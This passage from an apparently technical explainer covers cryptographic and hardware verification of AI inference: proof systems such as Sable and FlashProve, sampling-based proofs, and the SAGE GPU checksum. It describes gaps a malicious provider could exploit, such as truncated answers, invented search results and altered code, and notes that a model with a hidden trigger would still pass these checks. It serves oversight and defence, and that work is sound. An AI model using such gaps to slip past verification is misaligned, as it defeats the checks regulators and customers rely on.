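The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, say (1, 10), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here Br is (65, 87), and A(Br) and Cr are both (239, 543). If the server had reported 51 instead of 50 in C, Cr would have been (239, 553). For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications, while the full product takes 125 billion. A wrong result will almost never pass if the numbers in r come from a large enough range. Proof systems extend such random checks to the whole model, and the commitments stop the provider from adjusting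 its numbers after it learns the verifier's random choices.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (September 2026) reported that, on an ordinary processor, it took 104 seconds to produce a proof for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019.

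Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a rival system and compared it with FlashProve.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s, or 44 per second | 111 tokens per second |
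| Longest text per proof | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every token, the sampling and the stopping point | By default, one token chosen at temperature 0 |

Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial setup needs to read the same text. The processors differ, so these speeds are only roughly comparable. At these prices, a provider could prove selected answers, but proving all of them would multiply its costs.

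Sable's proofs reveal some of the values inside the calculation, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve avoids this leak, but its default proof covers only one token, and a provider can present a truncated answer as complete.

Both systems remove rounding noise by replacing the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers. The provider has to serve that version, or the proof won't match the answer. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a test text. On two broad tests of knowledge and arithmetic, its versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A regulator would have to examine and approve the whole-number version, because its text differs noticeably from the original model's.

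Song's own system leaves the served model as it is and proves only random samples of the work, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − σ)^k. With σ at one half and 105 samples, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who tries 2⁶⁴ times has almost no chance of passing. But under this setting a provider may compute almost half the work wrongly, or replace almost half the tokens, in every answer. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs. Song excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee, so the system is better suited to a customer who suspects that a cheaper model has been substituted than to one who fears sabotage. The largest complete test so far used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

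*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol in which the server commits to all its intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network and the weights involved. The verifier can check these in about 12 milliseconds, but gets no direct evidence about the rest of the calculation.

Modern assistants also search the web and run programs between steps, and a proof about the model doesn't cover those actions. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove only the model's core calculation for a single answer, so a malicious provider could invent a search result and then give a valid proof of the model's response to it.

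### A timed checksum on a graphics processor

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) also applies SWATT's approach to hardware that runs language models, using a timed checksum for NVIDIA's A100. The checksum covers its own code and keeps all 108 of the chip's processing units busy, so that running an attacker's instructions would cause a delay. Once the checksum has passed, the checked code hashes the program the user wants to run, establishes a secret key with the verifier and starts the program.

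In the fastest version, the loop has 428 instructions and a run takes 0.4941 seconds on average. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the shortest run took 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so they could still detect the change.

That version leaves out a defence against an attacker who runs altered code while the checksum reads a clean copy. The defence makes the code rewrite itself as it runs, which required a loop of 8,342 instructions and left a quarter of the chip's capacity unused. One extra instruction is a much smaller share of this longer loop, and it might run in some of the idle capacity. Ivanov and colleagues didn't repeat the test with this defence in place. They think NVIDIA could fix the problem, because it knows how the chip handles instructions.

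SAGE's verifier has to be in the same computer as the graphics processor, be given its exact model and clock speed, and test the fastest one present. A remote customer can't do the timing, so a protected program on the server's main processor does it. The customer must therefore trust that processor's hardware and NVIDIA's driver software, which runs outside the protected area. SAGE can extend trust from one chip to another that lacks its own protection, but a remote customer still needs trusted hardware. SAGE also checks programs, not weights, so the protected program would itself have to send the approved weights to the graphics processor, using the secret key to show that nobody changed them on the way.

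### Unchecked answers and approved triggers

A proof or a replay covers only one answer, so the verifier should wait until the answers have arrived and then choose at random which to check, as with saved requests. Proving 1% of answers with Sable would add 41% to 50% to the work of computing all the answers, and a saboteur who altered only a few would probably still escape detection. A hardware report covers every answer on the connection, but only for customers who check the report.

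The verifier also has to know that the hash or commitment belongs to the approved model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment for an open model from the published weights. For a closed model, the regulator would have to compute it from the file the evaluators tested, or watch the provider do so.

None of these methods can show whether the approved model was safe. If its weights contained a hidden trigger when it was approved, the hash will still match, the replay will reproduce the harmful answer token by token, and the provider can honestly prove that the approved model wrote it. A regulator has to look for triggers before approving the model.
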